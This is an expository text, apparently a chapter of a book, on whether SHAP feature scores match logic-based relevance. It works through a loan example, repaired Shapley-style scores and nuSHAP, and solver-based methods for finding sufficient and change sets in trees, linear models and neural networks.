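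People may not prefer counterfactual explanations, however. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied loan decisions and found that participants who saw counterfactual explanations reported understanding their explanations less well than those who saw feature-based ones. Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they gave no reasoning. Xuan and colleagues' participants were overconfident, so how well people feel they understand an explanation may not reflect what they can do with it.

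## Relevance: is a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature an error?

For the second applicant, who has only a guarantor, the set containing just income is the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal change set. Savings and the guarantor are in neither, and researchers in logic-based explanation call such features irrelevant to the prediction. A feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of the instance or, equivalently by hitting-set duality, to at least one minimal change set.

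SHAP nevertheless gives all three features a non-zero score. With the eight rows of the lender's table equally likely, its value function is:

| Features fixed | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| S | 1/4 |
| G | 1/2 |
| S and G | 1/2 |
| Any set that contains I | 0 |

The Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 then give:

- Income: (−3/8)/3 + (−1/4)/6 + (−1/2)/6 + (−1/2)/3 = −10/24
- Savings: (−1/8)/3 + 0/6 + 0/6 + 0/3 = −1/24
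- Guarantor: (1/8)/3 + 0/6 + (1/4)/6 + 0/3 = 2/24

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use the same rule and instance as an example of misleading scores. Their group has since built a replacement for SHAP in which irrelevant features always score zero. Whether SHAP needs replacing depends on whether the score of 2/24 is wrong or correctly measures something other than relevance.

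### How an irrelevant feature gets a score

The lender requires a high income from every applicant, and savings as well from those without a guarantor. The second applicant doesn't have a high income, so they would be refused with or without a guarantor. But a guarantor does change the decision for people with a high income and no savings, and SHAP's averages include them.

Huang and Marques-Silva use this construction to prove that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero SHAP score for any number of features from three upwards. They take a strict rule and a more lenient one, add a feature that switches between them, and choose an instance that fails both rules and has the switch set to lenient. The switch is the irrelevant feature with the non-zero score.

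Adding an irrelevant feature to an insufficient set never makes the set sufficient. Any sufficient set contains a minimal sufficient set, which by definition excludes the irrelevant feature, so the larger set would be sufficient without that feature too. The feature can still raise or lower the probability that the prediction holds, and for yes/no predictions a SHAP score is an average of such changes.

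An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Suppose a model predicts 1 when feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1. For the instance (1,1,1,1) it predicts 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Features 1, 2 and 3 each have a score of about −0.12, while feature 4 has a score of 0.17.

Reading the positive score as evidence against the prediction, outweighed by the other three features, is similar to a reading that *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects for another example. The paper's reason is that an irrelevant feature plays no role in changing the prediction either. Ignoring scores with the "wrong" sign wouldn't make the remaining scores match relevance, because the second applicant's savings are also irrelevant and their score has the same sign as income's.

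### A relevant feature with a score of zero

The reverse also happens. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two yes/no features, which comes from their earlier paper *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024):

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is (1,1), with output 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 is enough to guarantee this output, and changing feature 1 always changes it, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

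The average output is 3/4. It becomes 1 if we fix feature 1, 5/4 if we fix feature 2, and 1 if we fix both. Fixing feature 1 first therefore adds 1/4, and fixing it second subtracts 1/4. Each order has weight 1/2, so feature 1's score is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. Fixing feature 2 first adds 1/2, and fixing it second adds nothing, so its score is 1/4.

Marques-Silva gives a general form of this model. For any nonzero α, if the two outputs in the upper rows are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores α. Létoffé and colleagues extend the example to models with continuous features, including one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. In those models, an output counts as unchanged if it stays within a small tolerance.

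Cancellation can also occur in yes/no models. Suppose a lender consults one of two credit reports, A or B, and approves if that report is good. An applicant has two good reports, and the lender consults B. If all inputs are equally likely, the scores are 1/8 for report A, 3/8 for report B and 0 for the choice of report. The choice is relevant because a good report B and the lender's choice to consult B together guarantee approval, but neither does alone.

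A score of zero seems reasonable here. Consulting report B rather than A helps if we know only that B is good, and does equal harm if we know only that A is good, so on average the choice favours neither approval nor refusal.

The two-feature regression model has an additional problem, because SHAP averages the output values, while relevance depends only on whether the output stays at 1. Marques-Silva describes a partial repair that replaces the model's output with 1 wherever the prediction matches the instance's and with 0 elsewhere, then applies SHAP as usual. For the regression model, this gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 2 a score of 0.

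The partial repair also stops scores from depending on the choice of class numbers. In one of Marques-Silva's trees, three features score 0, 0.083 and −0.5, although only the first is relevant. Renumbering classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 changes the scores to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222. Users can also avoid this problem with ordinary SHAP by applying it to the probability of one class instead of to a class number.

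For yes/no models, however, the partial repair changes at most the signs of the scores. The second applicant's guarantor would still have a score.

### How often scores and relevance disagree

Marques-Silva reports counts for all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, again with all inputs equally likely:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
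| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% |

Each function has 16 instances, so the percentages would be lower if we counted instances instead of functions. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about 10% of instances and ranks first in at most 0.16%. Most of these functions also don't resemble models that anyone would train.

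Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked at published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 instances, or 19.7%. In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 instances, or about 17%. In decision diagrams they built from five public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The instances for the two trees were all possible combinations of feature values, so the rates among real patients or fruit could be higher or lower.

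One profile from the meningitis tree shows such a mismatch. Being over five, together with either living in a rural area or not vomiting, guarantees the prediction. The patient's lack of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant, but it scores −0.143, while living in a rural area and not vomiting score only 0.045 each.

For other patients, having petechiae is enough for the tree to make the same prediction, so the absence of petechiae removes one way to reach it. A doctor checking whether the tree makes medical sense would probably want to know that, but one who only wanted to know which facts settled this patient's case could ignore it.

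### The disputed premise

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, set out what they expect of a measure of importance. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody needs an irrelevant feature, either to guarantee the prediction or to change it.
2. A measure of importance should therefore give zero to irrelevant features and a non-zero score to relevant ones.
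3. SHAP does neither reliably.
4. So SHAP gives misleading information about importance.

The first premise follows from the definition and the duality, and the calculations above establish the third. The dispute is about the second.

Huang and Marques-Silva also offer evidence from adversarial examples, which here are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. They prove that a feature is changed in some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant. But the features changed in a minimal adversarial example are a minimal change set, so this result restates the definition of relevance and does not independently support the second premise.

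Huang and Marques-Silva report an objection, from critics they don't name, that SHAP and relevance might simply measure different things. They answer that they can't see what meaning the scores could have that would not mislead people. But the scores do have such a meaning, as shares of the difference between the baseline value and the prediction. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the property behind this, that the scores and the baseline value add up to the prediction. For the second applicant, 3/8 − 10/24 − 1/24 + 2/24 = 0. The guarantor raises the expected approval rate from 3/8 to 1/2, and the low income has to account for the fall from 1/2 to 0. If savings and the guarantor scored zero, the division would break at least one of Shapley's four conditions.

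The point is clearer in the earlier population, where 80% of applicants have a high income, 10% have savings and 10% have a guarantor. The lender approves 15% of all applicants but 80% of those with a guarantor. The second applicant's scores are then −0.464 for income, −0.024 for savings and 0.336 for the guarantor. A bank employee who wanted to know how this applicant differs from a typical one would be wrong to leave out the guarantor.

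Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already defended this reading of the scores against a different objection. Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, instead defend the scores by appealing to SHAP's record in published research. That record is some evidence that the scores are useful, but it has little bearing on the second premise.

An irrelevant feature can also matter to the applicant. A high income would get the second applicant approved only because they have a guarantor. If they got a raise and lost the guarantor, the lender would refuse them again. The applicant therefore has to keep the guarantor, even though it is "irrelevant" in the sense that they don't have to change it.

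Whether irrelevant features get a non-zero score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is one applicant with a high income, no savings and a guarantor, who differs from the second applicant only in income. The scores are then −1 for income, which is relevant, and 0 for savings and the guarantor, which are irrelevant.

Something similar holds for any yes/no prediction if the baseline is a counterfactual example that differs from the instance only in a minimal change set. Fixing any one of those features at the instance's value restores the original prediction, so the features in the set share the gap equally and all the others score zero. For the first applicant and a baseline with only a high income and savings, this gives the scores of −0.5, −0.5 and 0 calculated earlier. But the user has to find the counterfactual example first, and the scores then add no information to it.

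A less suitable baseline can make the mismatch worse. If the second applicant's baseline is a person with a high income and savings but no guarantor, savings gets a score of −1/3 and guarantor gets 1/6, although both features are irrelevant. In their initial experiments, Huang and Marques-Silva report, mismatches were far more common with baselines of this kind.

Létoffé and colleagues define scores as misleading if they don't match relevance, and under that definition the calculations alone prove that the scores are misleading. But users care about whether someone who sees the scores will make a mistake, and only experiments with people can show that.

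Indirect evidence gives the critics some support. Erik Strumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who helped bring Shapley values to machine learning, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true if "influence" means changing the average output for some set of fixed features. A reader could easily take the word to mean influence on this particular prediction, as Huang and Marques-Silva do. In the experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, people also read too much into a chart of feature importance, but they didn't have to judge whether a feature was relevant to one prediction. A direct test would show people the second applicant's scores and ask which features they would try to change.

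Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a single counterexample can refute a theory. Such a counterexample refutes the claim that SHAP scores identify relevant features, which anyone who uses a SHAP ranking as a list of things to change relies on. It doesn't refute the claim that SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline, because the second applicant's scores divide that gap correctly.

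### Scores built from sufficient sets

In a talk in July 2026, Marques-Silva said that Shapley's theory is correct and that the fault lies in the value function. The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the average output with a test for sufficiency:

v(T) = 1 if T is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

Each feature's score is now the share of orders in which it completes a guarantee. For the first applicant, the minimal sufficient sets are {I} and {S, G}. Income completes a guarantee in the four of six orders where it comes first or second. The guarantor completes it in the order S, G, I, and savings complete it in the order G, S, I. The scores are therefore 4/6 for income, 1/6 for savings and 1/6 for the guarantor.

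| Applicant | SHAP: income, savings, guarantor | Repaired: income, savings, guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| First (0,0,0), refused | −5/24, −2/24, −2/24 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Second (0,0,1), refused | −10/24, −1/24, 2/24 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Third (1,1,1), approved | 11/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

A repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, while a relevant feature does so when added to the other members of one of its minimal sufficient sets. These contributions can't cancel, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The scores also don't depend on the numbers assigned to the classes or on how common each input is, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline, but the scores can't describe how an applicant compares with other people.

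Because the new value function is all or nothing, a few unusual inputs can change the scores drastically. Suppose a model with 20 yes/no features approves everyone who has feature 1, except those who lack exactly one of the other 19. Only 19 of the 524,288 inputs with feature 1 are exceptions. But for an applicant who has all 20 features, only the full set of features is sufficient, so each feature gets a repaired score of 0.05. With all inputs equally likely, SHAP gives feature 1 about 0.45 and each of the others less than 0.003. For most purposes, SHAP's scores seem the better summary of this model.

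Létoffé and colleagues point out the close connection with indices of voting power, where the players are voters and a set is worth 1 if it can pass a motion. Other indices from that field also work with sufficient sets. The Banzhaf index counts sets of features instead of orders. Biradar and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024), propose three scores that use only the minimal sets: the responsibility, Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices. For the first applicant, the five indices give:

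| Index | Score of a feature | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Share of orders in which it completes a guarantee | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | Share of sets of other features that it makes sufficient | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of its smallest minimal sufficient set | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel | Each minimal set divides an equal share among its members | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
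| Holler–Packel | Share of minimal sets that contain it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All five indices give zero to irrelevant features and only to those, but they disagree about the rest. Holler–Packel doesn't even rank income first. Knowing which features are relevant therefore doesn't determine how to rank them, and a user still has to choose an index. In 2025, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva proposed further scores, based on the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, that also count sets that aren't sufficient. This makes them somewhat closer to SHAP, which gives credit for partial progress towards a guarantee.

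Repaired scores can also be harder to compute. In early 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that an efficient repair was possible, based on an argument about d-DNNFs, a class of logical circuits for which exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits. Anyone who could compute a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features could also decide relevance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score unless P = NP.

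### nuSHAP against SHAP

Their group's answer was to approximate. The program nuSHAP, which they describe in *The Explanation Game* (2025), estimates the repaired scores in three steps:

1. Record a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. The sample can be the training data or the inputs that SHAP itself generated.
2. Draw random orders of the features and add the features one at a time.
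3. After each addition, check whether every recorded input that agrees with the instance on the features so far has the same prediction. Credit the feature that first makes this true.

Létoffé and colleagues set the program so that each score had at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of its true value. This error bound covers the sampling of orders but not inputs missing from the recorded sample, any of which could break a guarantee.

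They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using 50 instances from each of the ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings have the same top five features in the same order and 0 when their top fives have no features in common. The measure gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, so two lists that agree only on the first feature have an overlap of about 0.7, while swapping the first two features of otherwise identical lists reduces it to about 0.5.

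| Dataset | Model | Mean overlap | Mean overlap, ignoring SHAP's signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 |
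| dna | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because repaired scores are never negative. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two programs' results are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the lower half of the table but not iris or mux6.

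The disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right, because the two programs estimate different quantities and could both be accurate. Marques-Silva's talk nevertheless cites this table as evidence that SHAP's results are of very poor quality, which assumes that the repaired scores are the correct standard.

The evidence is also stronger for corral and mux6 than for some other datasets. Each has six yes/no features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the recorded samples contained nearly all of them. Missing inputs therefore can't explain much of the disagreement on these two datasets, though ties might explain some. If several features have equal scores, the overlap depends on how each program orders them.

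By contrast, an overlap of zero on MNIST is weak evidence about SHAP. The images have 784 pixels, and the samples contained about 2,900 inputs on average. Repaired scores add up to 1, so the average pixel scores about 0.0013, which is below the program's tolerance of 0.0015. Unless a few pixels score much higher than the rest, nuSHAP's top five could be largely noise.

A better test of SHAP's accuracy is to compare its estimates with the exact values. Huang and Marques-Silva did this for 3,200 instances from six datasets with yes/no features. SHAP ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 instances, or 3.5%, but it misordered at most eight pairs in about 70% of the 3,200. A perfect order is a demanding standard, because ten features form 45 pairs and a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. The experiment measures only approximation error, which doesn't explain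 the score of 2/24 for the second applicant's guarantor, because that score is exact.

### Whether the repaired scores give the sets

Unlike a SHAP score, an exact repaired score shows whether a feature is relevant, so an applicant can rule out changes to any feature that scores zero. An estimated score is less reliable. If a feature completes a guarantee in even one sampled order, it is relevant, at least relative to the recorded inputs. But a relevant feature that rarely completes a guarantee might not do so in any sampled order, and would then appear irrelevant.

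Even exact repaired scores don't determine which sets are sufficient or which changes would reverse a decision. The first and third applicants both have scores of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Low income alone guarantees the first applicant's refusal, but high income alone doesn't guarantee the third applicant's approval. Changing only income would reverse the third applicant's approval but not the first applicant's refusal.

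These two applicants have the same scores because the minimal sufficient sets of one are the minimal change sets of the other, and exchanging the two kinds of set never alters a repaired score. If a feature completes a guarantee in some order, then in the reversed order the features before it are not a change set, because the rest, including that feature, are sufficient. Adding the feature makes them a change set, because the remaining features are not sufficient without it. Each feature therefore completes a change set in exactly as many orders as it completes a guarantee.

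Knowing the prediction as well as the scores doesn't solve the problem. The two four-feature lenders from earlier both approve an applicant who has a high income, savings, a guarantor and a house. Every repaired score is 1/4 for both lenders, but the pairs of features that guarantee approval differ between them.

A program that computes repaired scores also finds sufficient sets. Whenever adding a feature guarantees the prediction, the features added so far are a sufficient set, and removing unneeded features one at a time would leave a minimal one. nuSHAP could therefore report a few minimal sufficient sets, relative to its sample, with little extra computation.

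## How symbolic methods compute sufficient sets and change sets

nuSHAP tests a guarantee only against the inputs it has recorded. A guarantee for every input needs another kind of test, because most models have far too many inputs to try one by one. Symbolic methods write the model as a formula and ask a reasoning program whether an exception exists. Such a program can dismiss huge numbers of inputs at once, much as a person reading the lender's rule can see that nobody with a low income gets a loan, without looking at anyone's savings.

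### One query to a solver

Write A for approval. The lender's rule, A = I AND (S OR G), is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold:

- If A, then I.
- If A, then S or G.
- If I and S, then A.
- If I and G, then A.

To test whether a low income guarantees the first applicant's refusal, we add the conditions that I is false and A is true. All six conditions can hold only for an approved applicant with a low income. The first condition on the list rules out such an applicant, so {I} is sufficient.

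For {S}, the added conditions are that S is false and A is true. An applicant with a high income, no savings and a guarantor satisfies them, so lacking savings doesn't guarantee refusal. This applicant differs from the first in income and guarantor, so {I, G} is a change set.

Marques-Silva gives the general form of the query in the July 2026 talk. A set T is sufficient exactly when no input z satisfies both of these:

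z agrees with x on T, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

Any input that does satisfy both is a counterfactual example, and the features outside T then form a change set.

Several kinds of program can answer the query. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, such as "salary plus five times the bank balance is at least $225,000". A neural-network verifier decides whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. Vidal and Ferry add mixed-integer programming solvers, which optimise a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. They report that the best of these solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

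For a neural network, the formula describes each neuron. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the solver has two cases to consider for each neuron. A hundred such neurons can produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases. *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that bounds on the neurons' values can speed up the search. For example, if the bounds show that a neuron's sum can never be negative, only one case remains for that neuron. The formula expresses the prediction by requiring the output for the predicted class to be larger than every other output, so an exception is an input for which some other output is at least as large.

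The same model can be easy or hard to analyse depending on how it is written as a formula. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, computed explanations for small networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent. Finding one minimal sufficient set took 6 to 11 hours on average when they wrote the networks as a SAT formula, and 3 to 8 minutes when they used an SMT formula. A neuron in these networks fires when enough of its inputs do. An SMT formula can express this condition as a sum, but a SAT formula has to list the combinations of inputs that would be enough.

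The guarantee applies to the formula, which may not match the model in use. A programmer can make a mistake in the translation, or the lender can update the model and forget the formula. Kar and colleagues proved that their translation is correct, but such a proof doesn't cover the software that prepares the inputs. Errors are easier to catch in a counterfactual example, because a single run of the real model will show whether it works. No single run can rule out exceptions to a sufficient set, although running the model on many inputs that share the fixed values might reveal one.

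### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm uses these queries to find a minimal sufficient set:

1. Start with the set of all features.
2. Pick a feature and ask the solver whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

Here is the algorithm for the first applicant, (0,0,0), starting with income:

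| Try to drop | Set to test | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | {S, G} | none | drop |
| Savings | {G} | (1,1,0) | keep |
| Guarantor | {S} | (1,0,1) | keep |

This ends in {S, G}. Starting with the guarantor gives a different answer:

| Try to drop | Set to test | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | {I, S} | none | drop |
| Savings | {I} | none | drop |
| Income | ∅ | (1,1,0) | keep |

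This ends in {I}. Both cases take one query per feature. Testing each feature once is enough because if the solver finds an exception with a feature removed, that exception still applies after more features are removed.

The same procedure finds minimal change sets. It starts with all the features and drops one whenever changing the remaining ones could still reverse the prediction. If it drops the first applicant's guarantor first, {I, S} remains, and it can't drop either of those.

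When a prediction has many minimal sets, the user can partly control which one is found by choosing the order in which features are tested for deletion. The first feature tested is kept only if it belongs to every sufficient set, or to every change set when the search is for change sets. An applicant who wants recourse can therefore test age first. If age remains in the change set, every way of changing the prediction involves age.

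Dropping many features at once would be faster, but testing each feature separately doesn't show that they can be dropped together. Any two of the first applicant's three values guarantee refusal, so each feature can be dropped on its own. Dropping both income and savings would leave only the missing guarantor, which doesn't guarantee refusal. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that separate tests are enough to justify keeping many features at once. If the full set stops being sufficient without a certain feature, that feature belongs to every sufficient set. A program can therefore test all the features in parallel and keep each one whose removal makes the set insufficient.

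### Smallest sets and complete lists

A minimal set need not be the smallest. In the earlier points system, one feature is worth three points and 19 others are worth one point each. Approval requires 17 points, so for an applicant with all 22, a set of features is sufficient if it is worth at least 17. If the algorithm tries to drop the three-point feature first, it drops that feature and two others, which leaves 17 features. If it tries that feature last, it drops five one-point features instead, which leaves 15.

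Vidal and Ferry note that a minimal set takes a number of queries proportional to the number of features, while a smallest set requires a search over hitting sets. By the duality, every sufficient set shares a feature with every change set. One can therefore search as follows:

1. Keep a list of the change sets found so far.
2. Find a smallest set of features that shares a feature with each of them.
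3. Ask the solver whether this set is sufficient. If it is, stop. If not, the exception provides another change set for the list.

Suppose the list for the first applicant starts with {I, S}, and the program proposes {S}. The solver finds the exception (1,0,1), which adds {I, G} to the list. Now I is the only feature in both change sets, so the program proposes {I}, and the solver finds no exception to it. No smaller set can be sufficient, because no smaller set contains a feature from each of these two change sets. However, finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, and the list may have to grow very long.

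Finding all the minimal sets also relies on the duality, as Létoffé and colleagues point out. One method keeps a list of the known sets of each kind. In each round, the program proposes a set that shares a feature with every known change set and doesn't contain any known sufficient set. If the solver finds no exception, the program shrinks the proposal to a minimal sufficient set. If the solver finds one, the program shrinks the set of features outside the proposal to a minimal change set.

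| Round | Proposal | Exception? | New minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | yes | change set {I, S} |
| 2 | {I} | no | sufficient set {I} |
| 3 | {S} | yes | change set {I, G} |
| 4 | {S, G} | no | sufficient set {S, G} |
| 5 | none possible | | |

No proposal is possible in round 5. A proposal couldn't include income, because {I} is already known to be sufficient. Without income, it would need savings to share a feature with {I, S} and the guarantor to share one with {I, G}, but {S, G} is also known to be sufficient. The lists are therefore complete.

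Each round but the last finds a set that wasn't on the lists, so the number of rounds is the number of sets plus one. This is fine for the lender. But for the earlier model that approves anyone who passes ten of twenty checks, an applicant who passes all of them has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal change sets. A bank would have to stop long before it found them all. The sets it had found would be correct, but it wouldn't know what the others were.

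### Models that are easy to explain

The difficulty of a single query depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva's talk lists several types for which finding one minimal set takes only polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

A decision tree's prediction depends on which leaf the input reaches. A set of feature values is sufficient if, with those values fixed, the input cannot reach a leaf with a different prediction. Checking this takes one pass through the tree.

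A similar pass gives all the change sets. The tree from earlier that tests feature 1 first predicts 1 for the instance (0,0,1,1), and two of its leaves predict 0. An input reaches the first of these leaves if features 1, 2 and 4 are all 0, and the instance differs from this only in feature 4. An input reaches the second if feature 1 is 1 and feature 3 is 0, and the instance differs from this in both features. The minimal change sets are therefore {4} and {1, 3}, and their minimal hitting sets, {1, 4} and {3, 4}, are the minimal sufficient sets.

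A decision tree tests features in a fixed order, so the path an instance takes can include redundant conditions, even though people often treat that path as the explanation. Here the path gives the rule "if feature 1 is 0, feature 2 is 0 and feature 4 is 1, predict 1". The condition on feature 2 is redundant. The tree tests feature 2 because it sometimes settles the prediction without feature 4, but in this instance feature 4 is 1, so the prediction would be 1 whatever the value of feature 2.

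**Naive Bayes and linear classifiers.** A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent once the class is known. With two classes, each feature value adds or subtracts points for the predicted class, and the prediction holds as long as the total stays above a threshold. A set of feature values is sufficient if the total stays above the threshold even when every other feature takes the value that lowers it most. Dropping features in order, starting with those that could lower the total least and stopping before the set becomes insufficient, gives a smallest sufficient set, as with the 15 features above.

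In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the output. A single run can therefore test whether a set of a refused applicant's feature values is sufficient for the refusal. The run keeps those values fixed and sets all the other features to their maximum. If the output is still a refusal, any lower values of the other features would also give a refusal. The lender's rule is monotonic, so one run on (0,1,1) shows that the first applicant's low income is sufficient. The same conclusion took 524,288 runs for an arbitrary model with 20 yes/no features.

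Monotonic models are probably the most useful case for a bank. If a lender only allows models whose output never falls as an applicant's finances improve, it can find a minimal sufficient set for a 30-feature model by running the model 30 times. It doesn't have to translate the model into a formula for a solver, so it avoids translation errors.

Whether sufficient sets are harder to compute than SHAP scores depends on the model. For logistic regression, computing exact SHAP scores is intractable, but finding a sufficient set for the yes/no decision takes only sorting and addition. Sufficient sets can be harder to compute than SHAP scores for large collections of decision trees that predict a number.

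### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The formula can have one yes/no variable for each comparison in the trees, such as "income is above £30,000", and conditions that link these variables to each tree's vote, and the votes to the majority. An exception has to change enough votes to change the majority. Finding one is hard in the worst case, but Marques-Silva classes both random forests and boosted trees as efficient to explain in practice.

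Boosted trees add up scores instead of votes. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that uses MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that looks for the assignment satisfying the greatest total weight of conditions. With some feature values fixed and the trees' scores as weights, the solver can look for the largest lead another class could gain over the predicted one. If no other class can get ahead, the fixed values guarantee the prediction.

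Symbolic methods can also find the closest counterfactual example for these models. Vidal and Ferry compare four types of solver on collections of trees. Constraint programming, which searches through the possible values of each variable and prunes those that can't work, was the most versatile. MaxSAT did best when each tree casts a single vote. Another recent method first builds a map of the nearest counterfactual examples, which is slow, but then answers each query within milliseconds.

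Bayesian networks, the first models that researchers explained in this way, remain hard in practice, according to Marques-Silva's classification.

### Neural networks

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so programs often start with bounds instead of an exact search. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose three inputs are between 0 and 1. It predicts class 2 for (0,1,1). Suppose features 2 and 3 stay at 1 while feature 1 varies. One neuron adds the inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value is between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network gives an output between 15 and 22 for class 1, and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so {2, 3} is sufficient.

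When the ranges do overlap, an exception may exist or the bounds may be too loose. Bassan and colleagues handle this with smaller versions of the network, which their program builds by merging neurons that behave alike and keeping track of the error. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. If the test on the smaller network finds an exception, the program runs the original network on it. If the exception is real, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

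They compared this with ordinary deletion on three image datasets. These are the average times to explain one image:

| Images | Pixels | Ordinary deletion | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

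Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours, while Anchors took less than a second. The networks are also small by current standards, and the one for digits has about 1,400 hidden neurons.

The guarantees are also much weaker than those for the lender, because they allow the free pixels to change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a guarantee with the 0.001 limit would cover no other image that such a file could store. The 0.01 limit is still too small to cover a shadow across a traffic sign.

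A wider guarantee makes the explanation longer. On the digits, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. A list of 219 pixel values is too long for a person to use, but a picture can show them as a highlighted area. Bassan and colleagues found that 93% of the pixels in their explanations of traffic signs fell within the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is some evidence that people can make sense of the highlighted areas.

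The order of deletion also affects the explanation's length. On the digits, the average explanation had 231 pixels when the program went through the image in order, 176 when it used Shapley values to choose the order, and 153 when it used a measure of how sensitive the output was to each pixel. Contribution scores can't identify a sufficient set, but they have a modest use in choosing the order in which a solver tests features.

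*FAME* saves time by freeing pixels in batches. It uses bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could add to a rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. It can then free a batch of pixels at once if these amounts total less than the predicted class's lead. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, a leading exact program by Min Wu, Clark Barrett and colleagues, on four small networks. On the slowest network, VeriX+ took 185 seconds and found minimal sets averaging 338 features. *FAME* took 7.4 seconds, and its sets averaged 322 features even though it hadn't proved them minimal. On another network, *FAME*'s sets were larger, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+.

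Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, with five convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The exact method consistently ran out of time or memory. *FAME* took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels when each could change by at most about 0.008. They report a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the complete program, so the explanations contained between about half and three quarters of the image.

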